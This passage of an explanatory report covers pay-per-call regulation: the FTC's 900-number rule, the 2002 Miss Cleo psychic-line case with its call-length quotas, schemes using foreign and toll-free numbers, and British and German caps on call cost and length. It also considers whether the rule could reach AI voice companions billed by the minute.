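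A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a seller of live talk who had to promise a maximum might cut callers off mid-sentence or announce an absurdly high figure. But the FTC could have required sellers to announce the average length or cost of a call, which they could work out from billing records. This would have given new callers some idea of what to expect and made sellers with unusually long calls easier to notice.

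Congress suggested two measures that concerned time. In section 201(a)(6) of the Act, it told the FTC to consider making sellers "automatically disconnect a call after one full cycle of the program", which would have stopped a recording from starting again at the caller's expense. It also told the FTC to consider requiring a beep or other clear signal during live group calls, so that callers would notice time passing. The FTC included neither measure in the standards it proposed in March 1993 or in those it adopted. This fits the approach its staff had supported in 1991 of telling adults the price before they paid and letting them decide.

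Even if the FTC had adopted both measures, they would not have covered private conversations with a paid worker, such as the psychic readings at the centre of an FTC case in 2002. Such a conversation has no full cycle after which the seller could disconnect it, and the beep was for group calls. Congress also gave the FTC a general power to set additional standards against abusive practices, which might have allowed it to require a beep on private calls too. The FTC's 1993 standards for 900 calls were still in the *Code of Federal Regulations* in July 2026.

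The FTC also did not limit what a call could cost. A telephone-industry analyst at Consumer Action, a San Francisco group, told the Los Angeles Times that he was disappointed because California already regulated the price of 900 calls within the state. In March 1991, the state's Public Utilities Commission had capped what telephone companies could bill at $5 for the first minute, $2 for each later minute and $50 per call.

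At the highest rates California allowed, a call reached the $50 limit during its 24th minute. After that the seller still had to pay for the line and the worker but could charge nothing more for the call, so an extra minute benefited the seller only if it made the caller more likely to call again. Unlike the price announcement, the limit changed the seller's incentive. But it applied to each call, so a caller who hung up and dialled again could run up another $50.

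## The Miss Cleo psychic lines and their call averages

In February 2002 the FTC sued two Florida companies, Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network, which sold psychic readings over 900 numbers. Two cousins, Steven Feder and Peter Stolz, ran both companies from one office in Fort Lauderdale. Their television advertisements starred Youree Dell Harris of Los Angeles as "Miss Cleo", a tarot reader with a Jamaican accent.

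The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* describes in unusual detail how a per-minute seller managed the people who talked to callers, but it gives only one side. The companies' lawyer, Sean Moynihan, said their practices were lawful, and the case settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. But several former psychic readers have described parts of the same system.

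### From a free reading to $4.99 a minute

In the longer advertisements, Miss Cleo asked each caller for a first name, a city, a date of birth and a question. She dealt some cards, gave her advice and then immediately ended the call, which usually lasted less than three or four minutes. The advertisements offered viewers a "free reading" at a toll-free number. Only the first three minutes or so were free, which the advertisements disclosed in small print that appeared briefly, and they often omitted the price of later minutes.

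A viewer who dialled the toll-free number reached an operator or a recording, and learned that she had to dial a 900 number for her reading. The companies first told her the price during this call. It was $4.99 a minute after three free minutes, according to CBS News' *It's All In The Cards*. The 900 number's preamble repeated the price, and a computer then connected her to a "psychic reader", one of a national network of contract workers.

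The psychic reader first asked for the caller's name, date of birth, address and email address, then read them back and asked the caller to check the spelling. The companies used these details for further advertising and paid readers a bonus for each new address. The FTC alleged that these questions often used up all the free minutes, so the reading began only after the caller had started paying.

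Florida's attorney general had investigated the same complaint about two years earlier. In New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Pop Culture Phenomenon Miss Cleo Remains a Mystery*, assistant attorney general Bob Buchner said that administrative questions took up about two and a half of the three minutes in his office's first test calls. The company then signed an agreement with the state, and later test calls got three full minutes of reading, though the FTC's allegations suggest that other callers got less.

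### How the call average worked

The companies typically paid readers for each minute on a call. Harris told VICE's *Miss Cleo on Her Allegedly Fake Patois and Getting Ripped Off* that most readers earned 14 cents a minute, or about 3% of what the caller paid, while she earned 24 cents.

A reader paid by the minute has little reason to prolong a call if the next customer is already waiting. But if there are five minutes between calls, a reader on 14 cents a minute would earn $5.60 an hour from ten-minute calls and $6.72 from twenty-minute calls.

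The companies gave readers a stronger reason to prolong calls by tracking each reader's "call average", the mean number of minutes the reader kept callers on the line. According to the FTC, readers with the highest call averages received incoming calls first. Those with lower averages got fewer calls and sometimes less money per minute. The companies and their contractors also set a minimum average, often 12 or 15 minutes, and could remove readers from the network for falling below it.

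Suppose a reader's calls must average at least 15 minutes. If she answers one caller's question in four minutes, as Miss Cleo did on television, she must keep another caller talking for 26 minutes to make up for it. After four such calls in a row, the fifth must last 59 minutes. Each quick answer therefore makes it harder for her to give the next caller one.

A target for total minutes would not have had this effect, because a reader could have met it with many short calls. Presumably the companies cared about the length of each call because callers were harder to find than readers. They had to attract each caller with television advertising, and a call that ended within the free minutes earned them nothing.

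Refinery29's *What It Was Like Working For A Billion-Dollar Sham*, a first-person account by a reader who took calls on the Miss Cleo line in 2001, recalls a minimum average of 24 minutes. This differs from the FTC's figures, possibly because contractors also set minimums. Another former reader, Rebecca Barthel, remembered that keeping people on the line brought her more calls. Today I Found Out's *What Ever Happened to Miss Cleo the TV Psychic?* (2018) reports that readers with short averages received fewer and fewer calls.

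Other psychic lines worked in similar ways:

- A former reader recalls in Liberty Forrest's *The Truth About Working on a Psychic Phone Line* that she needed a monthly average of 35 minutes for higher pay and first pick of the best-paid calls.
- Quintel, a company that had earlier sold readings in partnership with Psychic Readers Network, gave readers a bonus for keeping callers on the line, according to Dinger's *Traffix, Inc*.
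- Bob Simpson, a retired chemist who worked on a $4.99 line, heard a recorded message from his manager each morning telling readers to aim for more than 15 minutes a call. Las Vegas Sun's *Psychic predicts another sucker will be calling* reports that he took home $296 for 1,693 minutes, for which callers could have owed as much as $8,400.

### Making a call last

The FTC alleged that once a reading began, readers deliberately drew it out by slowly reading back what callers had told them, asking callers to repeat it, answering questions vaguely, and not ending the call themselves. The companies supplied scripts or written guidelines that made readings longer. According to Barthel, readers were instructed to tell callers who wanted a quick answer that the reader first needed to feel their "vibe".

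Phil Leeds, a caller from Fort Lauderdale, became worried about the cost after several minutes and asked his reader for a number to call if the company charged him. She asked him to hold while she looked for it. After several more minutes, he concluded that she was keeping him on the line on purpose and hung up. His bill was $49.90, for ten minutes at $4.99 a minute.

Readers also allegedly lied about the charges, telling callers that their free minutes had not run out, that they had won extra ones, or that time on hold cost nothing. Some callers on hold heard that they would have to pay for the wait if they hung up but would get the money back if they stayed. Hanging up normally stops a per-minute bill from growing, but this lie made it seem more expensive than staying on the line.

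But the Refinery29 writer found that most callers were lonely and had stories to tell, though she had expected to do most of the talking herself. She had no trouble meeting her 24-minute minimum or keeping someone on the line for 45 minutes or an hour. Her last caller was an elderly woman with money troubles who believed that Miss Cleo had personally emailed her to call at that hour. The writer felt sick about it, but let the woman talk for well over 24 minutes and then resigned.

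That call is hard to classify. The woman chose to talk, but the companies had used a false message to get her to call, and the psychic reader had a quota that discouraged ending the conversation.

### The one-hour limit and the $60 average

The companies usually cut calls off after 60 minutes. An hour at $4.99 a minute costs $299.40, or $284.43 if the first three minutes are free. The FTC rounded the full price to $300. Stolz told the Las Vegas Sun in 2000 that the limit existed because callers who ran up a bill for several hours were likely to refuse to pay, and the company would probably have to write off the call. He said that 40% of callers did not pay, and that the limit also protected callers from talking too long.

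Even a seller that rewarded long calls expected to lose money if they ran past a certain length. A second hour roughly doubles the bill, but the seller collects less on average if the chance of payment falls by more than half. Stolz's company put the limit at nearly six times the $50 that California had allowed for a call in 1991.

Regulators said that callers paid about $60 on average. At $4.99 a minute, that covers 12 minutes, or 15 with the three free ones, which fits the minimum average call lengths in the complaint. The average call was also about four times as long as a reading in the advertisements. The companies may have set the minimums close to what calls lasted anyway, so the match does not prove that the minimums made calls longer. No published figures compare these calls with those of readers who had no minimum to meet.

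The totals are harder to reconcile. *Financial Shortfall In Miss Cleo's Future* (CBS News) gives the FTC's count of nearly six million callers. At $60 each, they would owe about $360 million. But *FTC predicts end to Miss Cleo calls after settlement* (Ho, 2002) reports that the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau said the service had charged about $1 billion over three years. At an average of $60 per call, $1 billion would be nearly 17 million calls, or almost three per person. The figures may cover different periods, but repeat calling would explain the gap. The Refinery29 writer thought that some people called once or twice a week, and a script for telephone operators at another of the cousins' companies included instructions for handling callers who had already spent more than $500 that month.

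### A disclosed price and six counts

According to the FTC, callers heard the price twice before they reached a reader, once on the toll-free line and once in the preamble. The announcement required by the 1993 rule therefore did not prevent the alleged prolonging of calls. It played before the reader spoke, so it could not protect callers if a reader later said, falsely, that the free minutes were still running.

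According to CBS News, many callers first realised that they were paying when they received a telephone bill for hundreds of dollars. Linda Harris of Carson City, Nevada, complained that a recording had promised a beep at the end of her free minutes and then three seconds to hang up. She heard no beep and was billed $143.25 for a 23-minute call. A caller who thinks her minutes are still free has no reason to hurry, so hiding the price helped the psychics prolong the call.

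The FTC's complaint contained six counts:

1. The companies falsely promised a free reading.
2. They or their readers lied about the cost of the call or of staying on the line.
3. They demanded money that people did not owe, for example for calls from telephone lines that customers had already given up.
4. They made repeated sales calls and gave people no reasonable way to stop them.
5. Their advertisements broke the 900-number rule by omitting, obscuring or contradicting the price.
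6. They broke the same rule by threatening to report customers who disputed a bill before properly investigating the dispute.

The FTC described the call averages, the routing and the slow readings, but did not allege that any of these was illegal in itself. They supported the first count, because a reading that a reader stretches beyond three minutes is not free. The second count came closest to charging the companies with prolonging calls, since the alleged lies kept people on the line, but they were illegal because they were false. If the companies had advertised the price honestly, none of the six counts would have covered a reader who spent 40 minutes on a simple question and told no lies about the charges.

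The FTC could have tried to challenge slow readings as an unfair practice, as it did the sales calls in the fourth count. It would have had to show that the readings caused substantial harm that callers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweighed. A caller who knows the price can hang up, so without the false statements the FTC would probably have struggled to show that callers could not reasonably avoid the harm.

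Kansas came slightly closer to treating the prolonging of calls as a violation in itself. In the Kansas Attorney General's *Journal Entry of Consent Judgment* (2002), the state alleged that the companies knowingly billed people whom a psychic had misled into staying on the line after their free time ended. This allegation also depended on deception, and the companies denied it.

### The settlement

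The federal court approved a settlement on 4 November 2002. The terms the FTC announced required the companies to stop collecting and forgive an estimated $500 million in charges, return uncashed cheques, pay the FTC $5 million and end all pay-per-call business. They did not admit breaking the law, but Reuters reported in *Psychic Hotline Settles Fraud Charges* that they acknowledged a "good-faith basis" for the FTC's charges. In a separate criminal case in Missouri that October, the companies and two of their officers pleaded guilty to unlawful merchandising practices, according to Violation Tracker, a database of penalties against companies.

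Customers had not paid the $500 million, and the companies might never have collected much of it. According to Ho, the companies had already collected about the same amount, so the $5 million payment was around 1% of their takings. The FTC announced no refunds for customers who had already paid. The terms it announced also did not mention call averages or readers' pay, which no longer mattered because the two companies had to leave the trade. Other sellers could still send the most calls to the readers who kept callers longest, as long as they advertised the price and their readers told the truth about it.

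## How pay-per-call selling moved outside the rule

The 1993 rule required price announcements only for services that callers reached through a 900 number. Over the next few years, many sellers began to charge for talk and recordings through toll-free 800 numbers, foreign numbers and monthly fees on the telephone bill.

The FTC had to start reviewing the rule within four years, and did so in March 1997. It received 34 comments and held a two-day workshop with telephone companies, sellers, consumer groups and law enforcers. The FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998), a proposal to amend the rule, summarises their views. Nearly all commenters praised the rule, and many reported a sharp fall in complaints about 900 numbers. Many also credited the blocking of 900 numbers, so the fall was not all due to the price announcements.

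Complaints about other numbers grew. At the National Consumers League, which ran a fraud information centre, pay-per-call complaints fell to 16th place among all complaints in 1994 but were back in 12th by 1996. That rise may not mean there were more of them, since one kind of complaint can climb the ranking when others shrink. The League also received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers in 1996, which is stronger evidence. People presumably made far more calls to 800 numbers, but those calls were supposed to be free and should have produced hardly any complaints about charges.

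The FTC had received about 9,000 complaints since October 1997 about "cramming", the practice of adding unauthorised charges to telephone bills. Many of the charges recurred monthly. In 1996 the League's centre received 85 complaints about one Texas company that had billed people for voice mail after they called an 800 number for a "free" psychic reading. Other callers found that one call had enrolled them in a "psychic club". A seller charging such a monthly fee profited most from customers who never called again and did not read their bills.

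### A call to Moldova

In February 1997 the FTC obtained a court order against a company called Audiotex Connection, whose alleged scheme used a foreign number and needed no conversation at all. The FTC described the case when it opened its review. Together with the FTC's later account of how sellers shared revenue with foreign telephone companies, it shows how the money moved:

1. Audiotex and others distributed a computer program to people who connected to the internet through a modem and a telephone line.
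2. Without telling the user, the program disconnected the modem from her local internet provider and dialled a number in Moldova.
3. Her telephone company charged her for an international call.
4. Part of that charge went to the foreign telephone company, which paid a share to the seller.
5. The call continued until she turned off her computer, which nobody had told her she needed to do.

The 900-number rule did not apply, because the number did not begin with 900 and the user paid only the toll for an international call. Under the law, a service counted as pay-per-call only if it cost more than carrying the call. The seller's income was hidden in the toll, so the user also had no right to the rule's dispute procedures. Blocking 900 numbers would not have stopped the call, and the FTC was still asking whether telephone companies could block such services without blocking all international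 calls.

The alleged scheme hid the price and prolonged the call. In another case, the FTC accused Daniel Lubell and others of persuading people to call Guyana and the Dominican Republic to enter a sweepstake for a free holiday in Hawaii. The defendants allegedly said the information was free while taking a share of what callers paid for the calls.

Sellers using 800 numbers relied on a different gap. The U.S. Code (1994) prohibited charging callers for information on an 800 number unless they had already agreed to pay or gave a card number during the call. Some sellers therefore created an "agreement" during the call by giving the caller an identification number, then billed the line's owner. A child or a visitor could thus commit the owner to paying, and customers could not block 800 numbers. Other sellers used a customer's bank account number as the identification number and withdrew money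 whenever someone quoted it. The FTC sued one such seller, American TelNet, in 1994 and obtained $2 million for consumers and a $500,000 penalty.

A third type of seller told callers to dial a particular long-distance company's access code before an ordinary number, and the company then shared the toll with the seller. The FCC effectively ended this practice in September 1995 by declaring it unreasonable.

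### Why sellers left 900 numbers

Consumer groups, state law enforcers and some telephone companies thought that dishonest sellers had moved to escape the rule. Sellers said they had moved because too many callers refused to pay for 900 calls, carriers charged too much to connect the calls, and other numbers let them offer similar services more cheaply. Consumer groups and law enforcers replied that these services were cheaper because callers could not dispute the charges.

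The sellers did face real costs. AT&T's fees took a sizeable part of what callers paid, and many customers were already contesting 900 charges before the FTC had a rule. But the cost explanation overlaps with the consumer groups' accusation that sellers were escaping legal protections for callers. Refused charges were expensive for sellers partly because one of those protections covered callers who refused to pay.

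The complaint figures show where the problems went, but not why sellers moved. Their conduct after moving is better evidence of their motives. A seller who moved only to save on fees could still have announced the price, but the defendants in the Moldova and Guyana cases allegedly hid it. This is enough to conclude that some sellers used other numbers to avoid disclosing their prices. The cases can't show how common this was, because the FTC picks cases where it suspects wrongdoing. To find out whether most sellers did this, we would need to know how many sellers on foreign numbers disclosed their prices voluntarily.

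### The power to extend the rule

Congress had given the FTC a remedy in February 1996, when it amended the 1992 Act to let the agency extend the definition of pay-per-call to "other similar services providing audio information or audio entertainment". The FTC first had to find that these services were susceptible to the unfair and deceptive practices that its rule prohibited. It could then cover them even if they did not use a 900 number or charge more than the cost of carrying the call.

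The FTC proposed to use this power in October 1998. Its new definition would have covered any telephone service offering audio information or entertainment if part of what the customer paid went, directly or indirectly, to the provider. One commenter objected that services funded from ordinary tolls were free, since callers paid no more than they would for any other call. The FTC answered that the rule should cover these services because their providers, unlike people who receive ordinary calls, earn money from the calls and so have an incentive to make people call often and "stay on the line as long as possible".

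The FTC would also have exempted services whose providers received, on average, no more than 5 cents a minute or 50 cents a call, because it thought providers had little reason to solicit calls for less. A company that charges a dollar a minute for an AI companion receives 20 times the per-minute limit.

Investigators could not easily obtain a seller's contract with a foreign telephone company, so the FTC proposed to presume that the company was paying the seller if the circumstances were suspicious. Examples included an advertisement telling people to call a foreign country for information unrelated to that country, or a sudden jump in calls to one number, like the one AT&T had noticed with Moldova. The seller could then present evidence that it had received nothing.

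The major changes the FTC proposed would have required sellers to disclose prices on more kinds of service, obtain clearer consent before charging and prove disputed charges. None of them dealt with call length or how sellers paid their workers.

The FTC never adopted the proposal and withdrew it in July 2023. In the withdrawal notice, it said that support had "proved limited" and that changes in technology had made the proposal less important. The first claim is surprising, because in 1998 the FTC had reported that almost everyone except the international audiotext companies wanted a wider definition. Support may have fallen in the later rounds of comments. The second claim is stronger but incomplete, because the FTC based it mainly on the decline of 900 numbers, while the proposal was meant for services that used other numbers.

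### The end of 900 service

AT&T stopped providing 900 service in 2004, Sprint in 2008 and Verizon, which had taken over MCI, in 2013. The last federal case under the rule came nine years before Verizon stopped. The FTC brought its own last case in May 2003, against Alyon Technologies in Georgia, six months after the Miss Cleo settlement. The Justice Department brought one more in March 2004, against Telemarketing, Inc., after a referral from the FTC. The FTC says there was less need for enforcement because there were fewer calls.

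The FTC also noted that people could increasingly find the same services free on the internet. This is plausible for weather forecasts, sports results and share prices, which a website can provide to everyone at almost no cost. It is less convincing for live conversation, because someone must still pay the psychic. The Miss Cleo psychic lines were still busy around 2000, when many free horoscopes must already have been online.

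The decline probably had other causes too, since refused charges and carriers' fees made 900 numbers less profitable and sellers could move to foreign or toll-free numbers. The rule may have driven some sellers away, but it cannot have been the only cause, because the trade was already shrinking before it took effect. The carriers' exits were probably both a result and a cause of the decline, since a seller that AT&T dropped had to find another carrier or close. Separating these causes would require yearly revenue figures for live and recorded services, before and after each carrier left.

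### The rule in 2026

The rule itself remained in effect. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 21 January 2025, the FTC asked the Office of Management and Budget to renew for three years its Paperwork Reduction Act clearance for the disclosures and reports that the rule requires. The rule's legal force does not depend on this clearance, but the FTC would probably not have sought it for a rule it considered defunct. The notice estimates that compliance takes 949,536 hours a year, 94% of it spent on customers who report billing errors.

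The FTC's *Supporting Statement for Information Collection Provisions of the Trade Regulation Rule* (2025) confirms that the requirements had not changed. It estimates that 5,400 sellers still offered up to 16,660 pay-per-call services, which would be a surprisingly large trade after the major carriers had left. But the number of services is the 2021 estimate of 18,110 reduced by 8%, so it does not appear to come from a new count.

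The rule was still in the *Code of Federal Regulations* in July 2026. The FCC had not discarded its own rules for telephone companies either. Its order *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) listed 386 outdated rules and requirements for repeal, but the only pay-per-call provision among them was one paragraph about an event that had already passed. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists 11 rulemakings likely to affect small businesses, none of them on the pay-per-call rule. The FTC normally reviews its rules every ten years, so it may not return to this one until the 2030s.

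### Whether the rule covers an AI companion

Suppose a company sells a voice companion through a smartphone app and charges the user's credit card a dollar a minute. The rule covers the app only if it meets every part of the definition.

| Part of the definition | Does the app meet it? | Can the FTC drop this part? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers audio information or entertainment, access to simultaneous voice conversation, or a service charged on completion of a call | Probably | No |
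| Charges by the call or by time, beyond the cost of carrying the call | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a 900 number | No | Yes |
| Does not charge under an agreement made in advance | Probably not | No, but it can define such agreements more strictly |

The app has no 900 number, so the rule does not cover it. If the company put the same companion on a 900 number and charged callers through their phone bills, the rule would apply as it did to the psychic lines, because the definition does not require a human speaker.

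Whether a companion provides "audio information or audio entertainment" is open to argument. Its speech is audio, and people often use companions for enjoyment. In 1998 the FTC read the phrase to include live services as well as recordings. The law also requires the seller to have "produced or packaged" the audio. A company that chooses the companion's character, voice and instructions arguably does this even if another company supplies the model.

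On the other hand, the user helps create the conversation, and the company could say it sells software or companionship rather than a programme. Typed chat is not audio under any interpretation. If the FTC covered only voice companions, a company could avoid the rule by switching to text, much as telephone sellers switched to other numbers.

The exclusion for agreements made in advance, which the law calls presubscription or comparable arrangements, is a bigger obstacle. Under the FTC's definition, the seller must disclose its rates and other important terms, including its name, address and a telephone number for complaints, and the customer must agree to the terms. The seller must also promise to notify the customer of price changes and use an identification number or something similar to keep other people from using the service. An app with clear prices and a password could meet these conditions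 fairly easily, while one that hid its rates would not.

The FTC also treats a caller as presubscribed if she gives a credit card number during a call and authorises the charge, provided that federal law lets her dispute charges on the card. The FCC's version, reproduced by FindLaw, accepts a card number only if the caller has heard an introductory message before any charge begins. The rules treat cards differently partly because Congress modelled the dispute rights for 900 calls on those for credit cards. Someone who pays for a companion by credit card therefore already has similar rights to dispute a bill.

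### Whether the FTC could extend it

The 1996 amendment lets the FTC drop the 900-number requirement, and Congress plainly wanted the law to keep up with sellers who changed how they reached customers. In 1997 the FTC asked whether anyone was providing audiotext over the internet and whether the rule should cover it, so it seems to have thought an extension was possible. An AI companion sold by the minute also creates the incentive the FTC described in 1998. Its seller could advertise free minutes and obscure the price of later ones, as the Miss Cleo companies allegedly did.

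The best argument against an extension is that an app may not be "similar" enough to a telephone service. The Act is written for calls, with an introductory message, a chance to hang up and charges on a telephone bill. Even the broad 1998 definition required a telephone call, and its internet example was a modem that dialled a number. The FTC was particularly concerned that callers incurred a debt instantly because the seller automatically captured their telephone number. An app user has to enter her card details first, which gives her a chance to see the price. But she does this only once, and each later minute can add a dollar without further action from her.

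The rule could therefore arguably be extended to voice apps, but the presubscription exclusion would leave few openly priced apps for it to cover. In 1998 the FTC acknowledged that it had no power to remove the exemptions for directory services and calls using telecommunications services for deaf people. The presubscription exclusion is in the same paragraph of the law, so the FTC presumably cannot remove that either. It could make the conditions for presubscription stricter. In 1998 it proposed requiring sellers to send written terms and a personal identification number before the customer first used the service. A company could probably satisfy a similar requirement with a sign-up screen.

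The main benefit of bringing AI companion apps fully under the rule would be a clear price before the first session. An app would only have to announce its rate, because the exemption for live conversation would probably apply to a chatbot whose sessions have no fixed length. To address prolonged conversations, the FTC would need to add a new standard, such as a regular signal that time is passing.

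An extension would also strengthen enforcement. In 1997 the FTC could already seek court orders and refunds under its general powers, but the rule added civil penalties of up to $11,000 per violation. The Act also lets the FTC make these rules through ordinary notice and comment. However, in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)*, the FTC criticises its previous leadership for "overactive rulemaking" and puts enforcement of existing laws first. It mentions no plans for pay-per-call services, so an extension to AI companions looks unlikely in the near future.

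## Limits on call length and cost in Britain and Germany

The American rule for 900 numbers required sellers to tell callers the price of live talk but did not limit the length or total cost of a call. In Britain, a seller of live talk cannot charge more than £40 for one call. In Germany, the price cannot normally exceed €3 a minute, and the telephone company must normally end the call after an hour.

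### The British limit on cost

From the 1980s until 2025, Britain had a specialist regulator for premium-rate services, called first ICSTIS, then PhonepayPlus and finally the Phone-paid Services Authority (PSA). The last edition of its rules, Code 15, required sellers of chatlines, live entertainment, sexual entertainment and professional advice to end a call once the charge reached £40. On 1 February 2025 Ofcom, the general communications regulator, took over the PSA's work and replaced Code 15 with *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024*.

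In its draft of the order, Ofcom set three thresholds for these calls:

- At £15, the seller must tell the caller that the charge has reached that amount.
- At £30, the seller must tell her again, and cannot charge any more unless she expressly agrees.
- At £40, the seller must tell her and stop charging. If she makes another call, the count starts again from zero.

Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024), which explains the final order, reports only minor changes to this wording. One makes clear that the notices must come during the call.

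On a British call, the charges stop at £30 if the caller says nothing, while on an American 900 call they continue. The British limit protects callers better than the beep Congress suggested for group calls, because they don't have to notice a signal and act on it.

The effect of asking a caller for consent depends heavily on who asks. Ofcom prescribes the form of consent for some services but lets sellers of live conversation choose their own, provided they can prove that the caller agreed. A recorded message asking her to press a key would probably make her think about the money, but she may agree without thinking about it if a friendly worker asks whether she is happy to carry on.

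Ofcom dropped the requirement to end calls at £40, calling it "potentially unnecessarily restrictive". It reasoned that callers are already protected if they pay nothing beyond £40, but it expects that sellers will in practice have to hang up at that point. As with California's $50 limit, sellers earn nothing more if the call continues past the limit.

The £40 covers only the service charge, which British callers pay to the seller. They also pay an access charge to their own telephone company. When the telephone company BT asked, Ofcom said it expected the access charge to continue for as long as the call did.

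A fixed limit is also easier to enforce than a rule against dragging out conversations. Ofcom can enforce the £40 limit using only the bill, but to judge whether a worker dragged out a call, a regulator needs to know what the worker said. Neither Code 15 nor Ofcom's order requires sellers to record live calls. The trade body Action 4 told Ofcom that sellers routinely record them, but a seller that did not would leave little evidence.

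### Spending reminders for text chat

The £40 limit covers only calls. For paid chat by text or picture message, which Ofcom calls virtual chat, the seller must notify users each time they spend another £10. If each message cost £1.50, 100 messages would cost £150 and the user would receive 15 notices. Code 15 already required these notices.

Action 4 worried about having to send free notices while someone was using the service. Ofcom answered that the gaps between messages leave enough time to send them. The notices help a user who has lost count, but they do not change what the seller earns from the next message.

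Sellers of live talk and virtual chat must also verify that their users are at least 18. One of Ofcom's reasons is that these services can be addictive or lead to long-term use. Adults can presumably become addicted too, but those who use virtual chat get only the reminders.

### The German limits on price and time

Germany's rules are in its Telecommunications Act (TKG), which parliament rewrote in the Bundestag's *Telekommunikationsmodernisierungsgesetz* (2021). Six sections matter most for a caller to a premium-rate line:

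- **Section 109** requires advertisements to show the price clearly beside the number, for at least as long as the number is visible.
- **Section 110** requires a spoken price announcement that finishes at least three seconds before charges begin. If the price changes during the call, the caller must hear the new price before it applies.
- **Section 112** caps the price at €3 a minute, or €30 for a call with a single charge. Sellers can bill in steps of up to 60 seconds.
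- **Section 113** requires the telephone company that hosts the number to disconnect any call billed by time after 60 minutes.
- **Section 115** prohibits charging by the minute while a caller waits in a holding queue on a premium-rate line.
- **Section 116** frees the caller from paying for any of the call if she did not hear the price, or if the call broke the price cap, the time limit or the rule on holding queues.

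Two of these rules might have curbed tactics alleged in the Miss Cleo case. A line that offered three free minutes would presumably have to announce its price again when they ended, so a psychic could not easily pretend the call was still free. The section on holding queues might also have helped callers whom a psychic put on hold at $4.99 a minute, if a court treated that wait as a queue.

The €3 cap is older than the current section numbers. An earlier Bundestag bill included it when sellers still used 0190 numbers, and a later Bundestag table lists it under section 66d. According to Bitkom (2020), a summary by industry associations, plans for the latest reform included tighter price caps and the same announcement rules for different kinds of service.

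Losing payment for the whole call is a severe penalty. If a call at €3 a minute runs to 61 minutes, the caller owes nothing, and the seller loses €183 by trying to earn another €3. Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, can also withdraw a number, prohibit billing for it and order refunds. It can impose penalties of up to €1 million to enforce its orders. In Britain, Ofcom's draft allowed fines of up to £250,000, but Ofcom does not say that a caller charged more than £40 would owe nothing for the call.

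### One call under both sets of rules

Suppose a caller wants to talk for 90 minutes at 3 pounds or 3 euros a minute. Without any limit, the call would cost 270 pounds or 270 euros.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Notices during the call | After 5 minutes, 10 minutes, and 13 minutes 20 seconds | None required if the price stays the same |
| Seller must stop charging | After 13 minutes 20 seconds | After 60 minutes |
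| Most the seller can charge for one call | £40 | €180 |
| Calls needed to buy all 90 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| Extra income from stretching a 4-minute call to the limit | £28 | €168 |

In Germany, a call billed by the minute can cost no more than €180 unless the caller has identified herself in advance, because the maximum of €3 a minute includes tax and the connection. A British caller pays an access charge on top of the seller's charge. If the access charge were 20p a minute and the seller let the call run for the full 90 minutes, she would owe £58 in total.

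The last row of the table shows how much a seller in each country can gain by prolonging a call. Neither limit stops a worker from turning a four-minute answer into a thirteen-minute one. But the British seller gains nothing from the fourteenth minute onwards, while the German seller earns the full price until the call reaches an hour. A British seller can also reach £40 sooner by charging more per minute, which would shorten the call without reducing its cost.

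The German time limit is no stricter than the 60-minute cut-off that the Miss Cleo companies chose, and it would not have affected their average call. A $40 limit would have stopped the charges after about eight paid minutes, so the companies would have had much less reason to demand that calls average 12 or 15 minutes.

### Interrupted callers and repeat calls

A limit interrupts callers who want to go on talking. The lonely callers on the Miss Cleo line might have resented losing a sympathetic listener after eight minutes. Ofcom addressed this by letting the call continue free of charge, but few sellers are likely to keep paying a worker to stay on a free call.

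German law lets a provider exceed both the price cap and the one-hour limit if the caller has first identified herself by a method that meets the Federal Network Agency's requirements. This suits someone who knows she wants a long conversation, but she has to decide before it starts. A seller might also make identification a routine step for every new customer, and the limits would then protect hardly anyone.

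Callers can also get around a limit by redialling. Ofcom's draft expressly allows this, and Germany's one-hour limit applies to each connection separately. But redialling takes some effort. To buy all 90 minutes in the example, the British caller would have to dial seven times and agree six times to go beyond £30, while the German caller would have to dial only twice. A worker can urge a caller to ring back but cannot do it for her, and the pause gives her a chance to think about the bill.

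Ofcom has set a spending limit that callers cannot avoid by redialling, but only for services provided to children. Sellers of these services can charge no more than £5 for a single purchase and £20 a month, or £5 a month for a subscription. For adults, the order requires companies to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to identify and reduce risks to vulnerable customers. This requirement might cover a lonely caller who spends £40 every night, but it sets no spending level at which a company must act.

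### Complaints and spending after a limit

In September 2023 the PSA applied a £40 limit to lines that charge callers for connecting them to another organisation, such as a company's helpline. The PSA's figures, which Ofcom reproduces, improved sharply afterwards:

- Complaints fell from an average of 38 a month in the 2022–23 financial year to 3 a month.
- Spending was 75% lower than in the year to June 2022.
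- The estimated harm to consumers fell from £10 million a year to £3.3 million.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the limit, because the PSA changed other rules for these lines at the same time. Ofcom also says that callers made far fewer calls. The limit is unlikely to explain most of that drop, since it matters only once someone is on the line. Since the changes, 95% of the calls have carried a single charge of at most £6, so at most one in twenty could have reached £40. The limit may have encouraged sellers to switch to single charges, but the figures can't show whether it did.

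Spending was probably falling anyway. Ofcom reports that businesses were moving services from premium-rate numbers to the internet and other number ranges, and that callers were choosing cheaper alternatives. The connection lines also give the seller less control over the length of a call than live chat does. Once connected, the caller talks to the organisation she wanted to reach, so the seller has little opportunity to prolong the conversation.

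The Communications Consumer Panel, which advises Ofcom, supported the limit but warned that a £40 call could still push someone on a tight budget into debt. It asked Ofcom to keep the amount under review. Ofcom answered with the same figures, which are a fair reply about connection lines but are little help in judging live chat, where customers are paying for a long conversation.

Ofcom capped the price of directory enquiries, the services that look up telephone numbers, at £3.65 per 90 seconds. Their revenue had fallen to £4.6 million by 2022–23. Ofcom attributes the fall to both the cap and a decline in calls, without separating their effects.

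A better test would compare the lengths of live chat calls before and after a £40 limit took effect, ideally alongside similar lines that had no limit. If sellers had been stretching calls, very long calls should become rarer after the limit, and many should end just as the charge reaches £40. That cluster alone would not prove that sellers had stretched calls, because the limit also cuts off callers who freely chose to stay.

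### A chatbot on a premium-rate line

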